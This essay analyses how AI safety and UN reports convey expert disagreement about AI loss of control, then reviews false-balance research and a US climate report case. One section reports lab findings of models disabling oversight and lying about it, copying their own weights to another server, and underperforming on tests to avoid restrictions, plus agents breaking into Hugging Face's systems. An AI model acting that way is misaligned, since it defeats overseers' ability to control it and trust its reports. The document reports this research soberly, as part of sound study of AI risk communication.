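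The 2026 edition is more direct about extinction than the interim report. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts believe "outcomes as extreme as the extinction of humanity are plausible". Others disagree, either because they think AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The 2026 edition cites six sources for the first view and four for the second. These citations are the closest the discussion comes to a count of experts on each side, though they don't establish a 60 to 40 split. The section on loss of control contains no probabilities, although the Forecasting Research Institute, which gave the team forecasts of AI capabilities, had also collected estimates of extinction risk.

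A reader of the 2026 wording might assume that half of the experts consider loss of control implausible and half think it merits attention. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers about humans failing to control AI, at least half put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. An even split would be about right if everyone who gave a lower figure thought the scenario implausible. But a person who answers 5% may well think the risk merits attention, and if many do, an even split overstates support for the view that loss of control is implausible. The 2026 wording may therefore be falsely balanced. Nobody can show that it is, because nonresponse could have skewed the survey results in either direction, and the evidence about future systems is too thin to settle the matter without a survey.

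Bengio and colleagues are at their best when describing experiments. They explain that loss of control would require an AI system with the necessary capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. They then describe what researchers had observed by late 2025. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it afterwards. In the same study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) to a new server. Some models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would restrict their use.

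Bengio and colleagues state the limits of this evidence alongside it. Most of these behaviours occurred in laboratories, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Agents lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. They conclude that nobody can yet tell whether such behaviours would grow into a real loss of control. That statement about likelihood is clear, but their use of "plausible" for extinction is less clear, because the word can mean anything from conceivable to fairly probable.

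The case for low risk gets less room in the 2026 section. The reasons for thinking extinction implausible take up half a sentence, which cites the limits of current systems, and those limits are no argument about future systems. The 2024 report described the philosophical objections to the power-seeking arguments. The 2026 section leaves out both the arguments and the objections, so a reader learns less about why a thoughtful person might reject the high-risk position.

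The three conditions partly answer the question of what would change the assessment, because readers can watch for them. But Bengio and colleagues admit that it is hard to say how much capability, or how strong a tendency to misbehave, should count as dangerous. After AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that all three conditions had been present "in a real system, not a laboratory". People nevertheless stopped the agents. Without a threshold, readers can't tell how much such an incident should raise their estimate of the risk of a permanent loss of control.

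The executive summary of the 2026 edition is the weakest part. It defines loss of control, states that current systems lack the capabilities for it, and notes that relevant abilities are improving, but it mentions neither extinction nor the disagreement about likelihood. It does report that economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs, so there was clearly room to mention a dispute among experts.

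### The UN Panel and the meaning of "balanced"

The executive summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* begins by promising balance, which the Panel defines as "evaluating empirical data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This is a sensible rule against cheerleading and scaremongering, but it has little to do with false balance. A report could satisfy it by listing ten benefits and ten harms in an even tone, while leaving out every disagreement among experts.

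The definition depends heavily on the word "undue". One expert may put the chance of extinction at 30% and another at 0.1%, and each may think the other's view unduly biased. The Panel would have to weigh their reasons to decide between them, or to decide that nobody can, and the definition doesn't explain how. The definition also refers to empirical data, but researchers have data on models that disobey instructions and none on human extinction, so it suits present harms much better than a dispute about systems that nobody has built.

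The Panel's disclaimer is also about agreement. In it, the Panel describes the text as "a broad consensus among its members" and explains that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". Forty people from many disciplines could hardly publish anything without such a clause, but readers learn from it only that some members disagree with something. They can't tell whether the dissent concerns AI literacy in schools or the survival of humanity, or whether it comes from one member or fifteen.

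The warnings are strong. According to the executive summary, the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Panel does not define a catastrophe, and the examples that follow range from fraud to biotechnology. It then states that "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" and that science can't guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In a later chapter on governance, the Panel describes the same methods slightly more mildly, as "underdeveloped".

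Elsewhere the Panel writes that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. It adds that loss of control becomes more likely as AI writes more of the code for new AI, because systems that might eventually outsmart people are harder to control. Its long-term outlook includes self-improving agents and an exponential acceleration of the technology. The Panel does not mention there that experts dispute whether this will happen and how fast.

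The Panel does not discuss extinction at all, so neither its findings nor its evidence gaps report a split on it. Its chapter on security names loss of control as a prominent risk and says that keeping increasingly capable agents under control is an unsolved problem, but does not mention that some experts consider loss of control implausible. The Panel lists seven areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including jobs, the environment and the misuse of biology, but not loss of control. It presents the list as examples, so the omission isn't a claim of certainty, but a reader could easily take it for one.

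The Panel describes expert disagreement on some topics. In its chapter on the economy, it sets out forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output, and explains the assumptions behind them. In a passage on deepfakes and elections, it notes that some experts see AI-enabled interference in recent cases and others contest this. It describes no such disagreement about control, although it repeatedly cites the 2026 Safety Report, in which a team led by Bengio described expert opinion as varying greatly.

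The Panel also does little to separate possibility from likelihood. The lack of a guarantee against catastrophe shows that one is possible, but not how likely it is. Nobody can guarantee that an aircraft won't crash, but passengers fly because they know roughly how often crashes happen.

### Judging the three texts

| Question | Interim report, 2024 | Safety Report, 2026 | UN Preliminary Report, 2026 |
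|---|---|---|---|
| Positions named? | Yes, three | Partly, in two broad groups | No |
| Numbers given? | No | No | No |
| Evidence for and against? | Yes | Partly, with little of the case for low risk | Mostly evidence of control problems |
| Possibility separate from likelihood? | Yes | Mostly | No |
| What would change the judgement? | Partly | Partly | No |

The oldest text presents the disagreement best, although its evidence is now badly out of date. Both Safety Reports clearly fail by omitting the numbers, so it is impossible to say how readers will think support is divided between the positions. This omission deserves criticism, but it is not enough to establish false balance.

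The UN text has a different fault, a limited case of false consensus. A reader who relied on it alone would not learn that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and would probably think they agree more than they do. But several of the Panel's statements, such as the one about models that already violate instructions, describe observations that people on both sides can accept. The Panel also called the report preliminary and did not claim to cover every risk. It said nothing about extinction, so readers are left uninformed on that question but are not told that experts agree.

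### From the reports to the headlines

News outlets emphasized very different messages from the UN report. Reuters chose the most alarming line of the executive summary for its story, which The Express Tribune published as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The headline is fair to the text because it keeps both the condition ("unchecked") and the "may". Moon (2026), in *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, led with the slowness of governments and added the Panel's remark that AI is "neither inherently good nor bad". The headline of Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) contained no warning.

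The strangest headline was The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. The Panel credited AI with speeding up research and did not warn of catastrophic harm to science. The headline looks like a garbled version of Bengio's statement in the United Nations press release that science cannot guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm".

That press release was also more alarming than the report. Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, described the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" as too high. Her mention of the species comes closer to mentioning extinction than anything in the report's findings. Xinhua quoted her but replaced those words with an ellipsis. None of the four headlines mentioned a disagreement among experts, but the journalists are hardly to blame, because the Panel had not reported one.

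The contrast was sharper in September. On the 21st the Panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, under a headline saying that the key risk factors for loss of control had come together. The next day Deccan Chronicle ran a story from the news agency AFP, *Facts Over Fear* (2026), whose headline went on to say that the Panel had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. A reader who saw only one headline would have had a poor idea of the Panel's view.

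According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty about one as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The brief separates what happened in the break-in from what might happen with more capable agents. This is a much better treatment of possibility and likelihood than the one in July.

However, the brief defines loss of control more broadly, which makes comparison harder. Its definition covers any situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". The 2026 Safety Report also requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. An incident can meet the brief's definition and fall far short of the report's, so a reader who moves between the documents may think the danger has grown when only the definition has changed.

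### Too alarmed or too cautious

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative on the expert panel that advised on the interim report, objected that its general tone was "excessively negative". The UK government printed his view in a short section on differing views at the end of the report. He accepted that the writers did not treat the future as fixed, but feared that their language would make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice.

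Seoighe's complaint has some force when applied to the whole report, as he intended, because the writers set out to cover AI's risks and left most of its benefits aside. It is less convincing for the section on loss of control, where the writers reported broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of it, gave the objections to the main arguments, and called the catastrophic scenarios hypothetical. The UN Panel's definition of balance would meet his concern about tone, but it would not help readers learn how many experts are worried or why.

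People who hold the low-risk position have more reason to object to the later texts. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues give their argument half a sentence, then advise policymakers working on loss of control that they "must prepare" for it. Anyone who thinks the risk is too speculative to guide policy would dispute that advice, but Bengio and colleagues never present this view. The UN Panel says the risk of losing control is growing and leaves out the low-risk position altogether.

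Nobody used the interim report's section on differing views to complain that the report was too cautious, but this is weak evidence that nobody thought so. The government offered that option to members of the advisory panel, whom countries and international bodies had nominated, but not to the writers or senior advisers. People who fear extinction can also reasonably complain that, between 2025 and 2026, the report dropped its separate mention of experts who consider loss of control likely, and its executive summary dropped the disagreement. The UN Panel's report did not discuss extinction, although one of the panel's co-chairs raised the danger to humanity on the day the report came out.

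Critics can also point to the 2026 summary's assurance that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. Five months later, AI agents broke into another company's systems. The break-in did not prove Bengio and colleagues wrong, because the assurance referred to situations with no clear path to regaining control, and people did regain it. But a minister who had read only the summary would not have known that some experts expected much worse, and could not have judged whether the break-in supported them.

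## What readers take from a report of divided experts

The two Safety Reports describe groups of experts who disagree about loss of control but do not give the size of each group. Whether the omission misleads readers depends on what they infer from it. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied similar inferences, mostly by giving people short texts about vaccines, climate change or economics and asking how much they think experts agree.

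### Expert votes with and without quotations

Koehler (2016) ran the strictest of these tests in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* He gave every participant an exact count of expert opinion, and also gave some of them two conflicting comments. Participants knew that he had picked one comment from each side, so the comments added no information about how the experts were divided.

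In three experiments, about 800 people recruited online saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten unnamed films, and estimated each film's overall score out of 100 on a review website. Five of the films had been widely praised and five had split the critics. Some participants also read an extract from the most positive review and one from the most negative.

People who read the extracts were slightly worse at telling the praised films from the divisive ones. The effect sizes in the three experiments were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations (researchers conventionally call 0.2 small). The average gap between the two kinds of film in raw scores narrowed by only 1.1 and 0.4 points in the first two experiments. It narrowed by 4.6 points in the third, where people could not skip the extracts because they had to rate each one before judging the film.

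The extracts had a much larger effect on people's general impression. After the third experiment, Koehler asked how much the critics had agreed across all ten films. The average rating was 3.63 among people who had seen only the counts and 2.53 among those who had also read conflicting extracts, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. It was 4.48 among people who had read two middling extracts for each film. Quotations can therefore make experts look more divided or more united than the count alone does. An editor who quotes only moderate experts risks giving a false impression of consensus, even with the count printed beside the quotations.

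Koehler then used real votes and comments from a panel of leading American economists. Each of 393 people read one statement. Among the economists, 93% agreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than rules such as fuel-economy standards, while 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. They were more divided on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38% agreeing, 27% uncertain and 36% disagreeing.

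One question was how likely two randomly chosen economists were to share an opinion. Anyone could work this out from the table by squaring the shares and adding them up:

- carbon tax: 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² ≈ 0.87
- minimum wage: 0.38² + 0.27² + 0.36² ≈ 0.35

Conflicting comments considerably lowered perceived agreement on issues where economists mostly agreed, but barely lowered it where they were divided. On the high-consensus issues, the comments also made people less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. These effects were modest. The extra drop in perceived agreement on high-consensus issues accounted for 2.8% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, and the corresponding figure for the policy question was 1.9%.

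The order of the comments also affected people's views on policy. Those who read the supporting economist's comment first rated the case for acting on expert opinion at 3.25 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for those who read the opponent's first. Whether the table came before or after the comments made no detectable difference.

### Vaccines, climate and lie detection

Most other researchers have used news articles. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, claims for it only, claims against it only, or something unrelated. Those who read both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe experts were divided.

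Unlike Koehler's participants, these readers had no count of experts on each side to correct the impression. Terzian argues that people in this position may be reasoning soundly, because a balanced report may be their only evidence about a specialised subject, and it is then rational for them to conclude that the evidence is balanced. This argument fits the AI reports better than Koehler's experiments do, because the AI reports also give no numbers.

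Not every experiment of this kind has found an effect. Koehler describes one by Julia Corbett and Jessica Durfee, in which mentioning studies with opposite results in a newspaper article made readers less sure of the science, but quoting an expert who disagreed did not reliably do so. In another, by Jakob Jensen and Ryan Hurley, reading conflicting articles made people see more uncertainty on one issue and less on another.

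*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) found, in a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans, that even modest amounts of scientific dissent reduced support for environmental policy. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen concluded that the public assumes scientists almost entirely agree unless told otherwise, so news of even a few sceptics surprises people. But support can be high because people are misinformed. If a minority of scientists really does disagree, the people who heard nothing about the debate had the less accurate picture.

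Han, Snook and Day (2026), in *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?*, tested false balance on a subject where most people start out disagreeing with the experts. Their 307 participants read that nearly 90% of experts consider body language and other non-verbal cues unreliable for detecting lies. Adding three comments from an expert on each side still lowered both the consensus participants perceived and their support for policies in line with the expert majority. Koehler's result therefore seems to hold outside films and economics.

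### Forgetting the numbers or failing to use them

In Koehler's economics experiment, participants gave too little weight to the number of experts on each side, even though the table showing those numbers was on the same screen as the questions. Forgetting therefore cannot explain the result, though over weeks readers may well forget the numbers and remember only that each side had an expert.

Koehler suggests several reasons, one of which is that people don't sufficiently account for how the evidence was selected. In an older experiment, people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard and formed a worse view of prison guards in general, even when they knew the guard was unusually cruel. Similarly, a reader may know that a journalist went looking for a dissenter and still treat the dissenter as a typical expert.

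Another is that two opposing comments lead people to picture the field as two camps, which draws their estimates towards an even split. A simple formula shows what this would do. If the true share of experts on one side is *p* per cent, and the reader gives a weight *w* to an even split, the perceived share is

(1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × 50

and the error is *w* × |*p* − 50|. Suppose *w* is 0.2. A 93% majority then looks like 84.4%, an error of 8.6 points, while a 60% majority looks like 58%, an error of only 2 points. This matches the pattern Koehler found, in which the comments did most of their damage where economists agreed. But he did not design the experiments to find the cause, and other explanations also fit. The sight of two experts contradicting each other may simply make people feel less sure of everything they have read on the subject.

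Koehler thought it less likely that the comments merely distracted people with irrelevant material, because in the film experiments, two typical reviews that did not conflict had less effect. People may instead be neglecting how the comments were chosen, in which case a report might help by explaining the selection more clearly. Or they may be dividing the field into two camps, in which case the number of positions a report names could change their estimates.

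### How far a statement of the evidence helps

Weight-of-evidence statements are the usual remedy for false balance, and the best result for them comes from research on climate change. Imundo (2021) ran three experiments with the psychologist David Rapp and found that contrarian views lowered perceived consensus even when a mainstream view appeared alongside them, regardless of the contrarian's expertise. But perceived consensus did not drop among people who then read a weight-of-evidence statement, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the scientific view. In Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), Imundo and Rapp called such statements a promising way to include fringe views without making settled ideas look controversial.

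*The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) reached a more cautious conclusion. In its tests, articles that showed how experts were spread across competing claims removed some, but not all, of the uncertainty readers perceived. Koehler also cites work by Katherine Kortenkamp and Bianca Basten in which describing an expert as one of the few who disagreed did not fully undo the effect.

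Koehler's findings are compatible with Imundo and Rapp's because the experiments made different comparisons. Koehler compared people who saw a count and two comments with people who saw only the count, so he measured how much the comments weakened the count's effect. Imundo and Rapp tested whether a statement could undo the damage contrarian claims had already done. A statement can undo most of that damage, but readers may still end up slightly further from the truth than if they had never seen the quotations.

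Presentation also seems to matter. Koehler describes a study by Graham Dixon and colleagues on the supposed link between vaccines and autism. In that study, a numerical statement did more to offset false balance when it appeared with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

Giving the majority more speakers is much less effective. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, mostly university students, a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. Some saw three advocates of vaccination face three deniers, and others saw five advocates face one. The extra advocates did not measurably reduce the damage done by the deniers in any of the three experiments, even when all of the advocates spoke. In the two larger experiments, at least 80% of viewers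 remembered exactly how many people were on each side, which is further evidence that poor memory is not the problem.

Schmid and his co-authors had more success with a warning, a short explanation of false balance that some participants read before the discussion. In the second experiment, the warning reduced the harm to attitudes, intentions to vaccinate and confidence in vaccines, accounting for between 1.9% and 3.7% of the remaining variation. In the third, it helped with intentions and confidence, but not significantly with attitudes. A warning had minimal effect in a later experiment by Han and her colleagues, so it is not a dependable remedy.

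Rebutting the denier's argument worked better than the warning. In the second experiment, an advocate's rebuttal accounted for 5.9% to 10.8% of the remaining variation, two to four times as much as the warning did for the same measures. This supports Gerken's preference for giving reasons over merely counting experts. But the denier in the experiment was wrong, so a good rebuttal existed. When each side of a dispute has reasonable answers to the other, a report that prints one side's rebuttal without the other's reply would create a new imbalance.

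### Disagreement is the costliest kind of uncertainty

Expert disagreement is one of four types of uncertainty that Gustafson and Rice (2020) distinguish in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, which covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. They call it consensus uncertainty, and it also includes conflict in the evidence. The other three types are deficient uncertainty, a known gap in knowledge; technical uncertainty, a range or probability, such as a 65% chance; and scientific uncertainty, the general possibility that later research will overturn what people now believe.

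Most of the negative effects, such as lower belief in a claim or lower credibility, came from experiments on consensus uncertainty, which never had a positive effect. Technical uncertainty had either positive effects or none. These results suggest that readers react differently to "the chance is between 1% and 20%" and "some experts say 1% and others say 20%", even though both may describe the same state of knowledge.

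A later meta-analysis had mostly similar results, though the negative effects were small. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that reporting disagreement raised people's sense of uncertainty by 0.41 standard deviations, about three times as much as reporting a numerical range or probability. Reporting disagreement worsened attitudes by only 0.12 standard deviations and had no significant effect on credibility or on what people intended to do. Contrary to the earlier review, the meta-analysis found that technical uncertainty worsened attitudes, but this result came from just three studies.

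Fear of losing readers' trust is a weak reason to keep uncertainty out of a report. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust, and 23 of the studies showed no effect. Trust may still be lower when experts contradict each other. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which half the experts reported a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease and the other half denied it. People trusted these sources less than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain.

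That comparison is unusually relevant to AI because neither version describes a majority for or against the link. Bengio and colleagues make both kinds of statement in the 2026 Safety Report. They write first that expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly, and then that nobody can yet tell where the behaviour seen in laboratories will lead. Readers may find the second statement more credible, but substituting it for the first would be misleading, since some experts are confident that they can tell.

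### From short news items to AI reports

None of the experiments described here dealt with AI risk or set out to test government officials. The biggest obstacle to applying them to AI reports is that nearly all covered questions on which most experts were known to agree. Researchers could call a reader mistaken for thinking that experts were divided about vaccines and autism, but a reader who comes away from an AI report thinking that experts are divided about extinction is correct.

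Assuming an even split also risks a smaller error about AI researchers than about climate scientists, for whom it is off by 47 points. In the 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. If these researchers were between half and twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be between 23% and 68%, and a guess of 50% would be wrong by about 27 points at most. Koehler's results for divided issues also suggest a smaller error, because conflicting comments hardly changed what people thought about the minimum wage.

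But readers of the AI reports, unlike Koehler's participants, are not told how many experts hold each view. They have little to go on except the even split, so *w* in the formula could be close to 1. The number of groups a report names might then affect readers' estimates more than anything else. The interim report named three groups of experts and the 2026 edition named two. Readers who divide the field evenly would assume that a third of experts considered loss of control implausible in 2024 and that half did in 2026, even if no expert had changed their mind. Koehler's explanation predicts this, but he did not test it.

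The length of the reports could help or hurt. Guo and colleagues found that longer texts made people feel slightly less uncertain, but the longest text they analyzed had 1,227 words, so the trend may not hold for a report of many chapters. An official who reads only the executive summary is more like the people in the experiments. The 2026 summary did not mention the disagreement about loss of control, so its readers are like the Americans who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Those Americans seem to have assumed that scientists agreed. Officials may instead assume that scientists disagree about AI, especially after the public arguments of September 2026.

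The effect of reporting expert disagreement may also depend on the topic. In *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) tested 2,247 Americans and found that disagreement had a negative effect when the topic was climate change but not when it was genetically modified food. AI may resemble genetically modified food because it is a technology, or climate change because the argument is about a global danger.

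It is equally hard to predict how officials would differ from students and online volunteers. Officials have advisers and practice in reading technical documents, and may be better at discounting a lone dissenter. But unlike people guessing the scores of unnamed films, they have a stake in the answer, and officials in a government that would rather wait have a reason to remember the disagreement. Their policy expertise also may not help them notice who benefits from a claim. Participants in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* were fairly insensitive to signs that a scientist had a conflict of interest.

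### An experiment with officials

A direct test would ask officials who work on technology policy to read a two-page summary of the evidence on loss of control. Researchers would randomly give them one of four versions:

1. a summary that does not mention any disagreement;
2. the same summary with the 2026 report's wording about what "some experts" and others believe;
3. the second version with the survey results, their response rates and their limits;
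4. the third version with the main reasons for each position.

Before and after reading, each official would estimate what share of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more, giving both a single number and a range. The range matters because nobody knows the true share. An official who answers "between 25% and 65%" has understood the evidence better than one who confidently answers 45%. The researchers would also ask whether experts agree enough to guide policy, and which measures the official would support. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether officials forget the numbers and remember only that there were two sides.

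The main difficulty is finding enough officials. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people in each group. For an effect of 0.3, close to those in Koehler's first two experiments, that is about 175 in each group, or 700 officials for all four versions. Researchers could use fewer officials by having each one read about several subjects, as Koehler did with films, or by testing all four versions on the public and only the second and third on officials.

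Leaving out the numbers would be the main fault in the AI reports if officials who read the second version guessed close to 50% with narrow ranges, while those who read the third gave wide ranges that fitted the surveys. If both groups guessed close to 50%, adding a sentence about the surveys would not be enough. If officials who read the first version already believed experts were divided, leaving the disagreement out of the executive summary would have done less harm than it seems.

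## Whether recording a split makes it official

The worry about reports that record expert disagreement rests on a short argument:

1. An official report gives standing to every position it names.
2. A position that a report names without its weight gains more standing than its evidence earns.
3. Governments treat a position in an official report as an approved basis for policy.

Therefore a split among scientists becomes an official one, and a government can pick whichever side suits it.

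A climate report that the US Department of Energy published in July 2025 is a good test of whether recording a split makes it official. In about four months, the views of five critics of mainstream climate science became part of the case for a federal rule. A lawsuit later made public the emails in which the authors and officials discussed the work.

### How the department chose its authors

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" was the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks, and the second Trump administration wanted to repeal it. In late March 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, brought together five people to write about the science. Around the same time, the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National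 Climate Assessment, the government's review of the evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

The Department of Energy (2025) named the five as John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. Christy had testified at 20 congressional hearings and Curry at 13, and Koonin had written a bestselling book about climate science in 2021. Their views had some standing in Washington before the department published the report.

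In *Impacts of Carbon Dioxide Emissions on the U.S. Climate* (2025), a draft dated 15 July, Christy, Curry and three colleagues accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argue that climate models exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather show no long-term trend, and that the warming "might be" less damaging to the economy than people commonly believe. In its press release two weeks later, the US Department of Energy wrote that the damage "appears to be" smaller, which is a firmer claim.

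The writers had less than two months to produce a first version and could not cover everything, so they looked for topics that were, among other things, "downplayed in, or absent from, recent assessment reports". This would suit a companion volume to those assessments, but anyone who read only this report would mostly see the points on which its writers thought those assessments had gone wrong.

The five took the job on condition that no official would edit their text, and both they and Wright, in his foreword, write that none did. Even if that is true, a minister who chooses all the authors has little need to edit their text. If one climate scientist in ten shared the group's views, five chosen at random would all share them about once in 100,000 draws (0.1^5). The group's unanimity therefore results from how Wright chose it, and is no evidence of how many scientists agree.

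The emails also show what some participants wanted the report to do. *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* (Waldman, 2026) quotes one in which Spencer hoped to provide enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the EPA's original reasoning into question. Travis Fisher, the department adviser who organised the group, sent the authors relevant passages of the Clean Air Act, offered to help with "targeting your work", and promised closer coordination with the EPA lawyers who were drafting the repeal. Raising doubt was easier than winning the scientific argument, because the authors only had to make the argument look unfinished.

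Spencer told Waldman that nobody had pressured the authors over their conclusions. He thought it hypocritical to criticise the report as a government tool, since governments use the IPCC's reports the same way. He is right that being useful to a government doesn't discredit a report. But hundreds of scientists spend years on an IPCC assessment, while the five people who wrote this report were picked by one minister and worked in private for a few months.

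### How other scientists responded

The first criticism came from the department's own scientists, eight of whom reviewed the text. One called a passage on climate modelling an "unjustified (and at worst a biased) judgement". Another objected to Wright's foreword. Wright had accused others of confusing science with policy, then declared that climate change was not the greatest threat facing humanity. The reviewer considered that claim an unlabelled value judgement.

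Fisher predicted in an email that the authors would reject most of the comments. McKitrick told Waldman that they reviewed every comment carefully, revised the draft and had enough time, though the schedule was "a bit tight". The schedule seems to have been very tight. In August, Koonin circulated the version that had gone to the reviewers, apparently the draft of 15 July, and wondered whether publishing it would reveal "too much of how the sausage was made". The final report is dated 23 July, so the review and revisions together took eight days at most.

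Outside the government, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler led a group of 85 colleagues who judged the report "not scientifically credible", according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*. Another 114 public health researchers sent the EPA a rebuttal. Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist, complained that the report cited her finding that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide but ignored the effect on their quality. At double the concentration, wheat and rice had about 10% less protein and 30% less of the B vitamins. The contents page of the July draft lists a short section on nutrient loss, so her complaint is stronger as one about emphasis than omission.

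The most authoritative reply was the National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025). The report concluded that the science linking emissions to public harm had become stronger since 2009, according to *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick 2026). The National Academies has every such study independently peer reviewed, and an appendix to this one discloses committee members' unavoidable conflicts of interest.

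Official publication clearly got the five authors attention, since scientists would hardly have organised in such numbers against a blog post. But most of that attention was detailed criticism, so the report gave its authors standing with the officials who had commissioned it and very little with other scientists.

### The lawsuit over the group

Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued over how the department had set up the group. They sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires outside advisers on policy to meet openly and represent a balance of viewpoints. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Newly Disclosed Records Show Trump Administration’s Unlawful Actions* (2026) reports at least 18 secret meetings, based on more than 68,000 pages of records. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2025) had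 already complained in a letter to Wright that nobody in the group agreed with the scientific consensus.

The government eventually stopped contesting the claim that it had broken transparency laws, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young declared that the Act applied to the group. He noted that the department did not dispute having met in private and picked members whose views were not balanced, according to a news report reposted by the International District Energy Association (2026). He was satisfied that releasing the records had made up for the secrecy. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that he also dismissed the EPA from the case, finding "no persuasive evidence" that anyone outside the Department of Energy had violated the Act.

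Young ruled on how the department had formed the group, not on whether its science was right. His ruling also leaves open what balance should look like. The plaintiffs argued that the committee was not "fairly balanced", a phrase quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). If this meant equal numbers from each side, the law would require false balance whenever the evidence is lopsided. A small committee also can't easily avoid false balance. One dissenter among five members would hold 20% of the seats, while one among the 40 members of the UN's AI panel would hold 2.5%.

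### What part the report played in the repeal

The administration had set out to reconsider the endangerment finding before the group existed. President Trump ordered a review on 20 January 2025. Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, recommended a reconsideration on 19 February and announced on 12 March that the agency would go ahead with it. Wright assembled the group about two weeks later.

On 29 July the EPA proposed the repeal, and the Department of Energy released the report as part of it. The EPA cited the group's work at least 16 times. The proposal's scientific argument, offered as an alternative to its legal ones, "relied heavily" on a draft from 27 May, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*. That draft was older than the version the department's reviewers apparently saw. The Department of Energy's *Notice of availability* (2025) still described the report as a draft and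 invited comments on it, even though the EPA was already using it as evidence.

Seven months later, the EPA (2026) wrote in its final rule that it was not relying on the group's report "for any aspect of this final action". It argued instead that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects, that a decision of this size belongs to Congress, and that limits on American vehicles would barely affect the climate. Dessler thought the agency had dropped the report because it could not have defended it in court. The EPA's own explanation was that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles and so did not need to settle the science. These explanations could both be true, and the EPA also mentioned "concerns raised by some commenters" about the report.

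Some of the group's position may have remained in the final rule without the citation. The five had included a case study of American vehicle emissions, and the department described the effect of US policy on the climate as "undetectably small" in its press release. The EPA made much the same point in the final rule, estimating that if every American vehicle stopped emitting greenhouse gases, the world would be about 0.037°C cooler in 2100. It based this estimate on its own modelling and on modelling that commenters had submitted, so the similarity does not prove that the group influenced the rule. The estimate also depends on accepting climate models, but the five had written that the most detailed ones "offer little guidance" on how the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

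The EPA also kept referring to scientific controversy after dropping the only official report that made the controversy look serious. It wrote that it could not resolve "remaining scientific controversies" in this rule, and that Zeldin still had concerns about the science behind the 2009 finding. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* called the repeal "deceptive on science" despite its legal reasoning.

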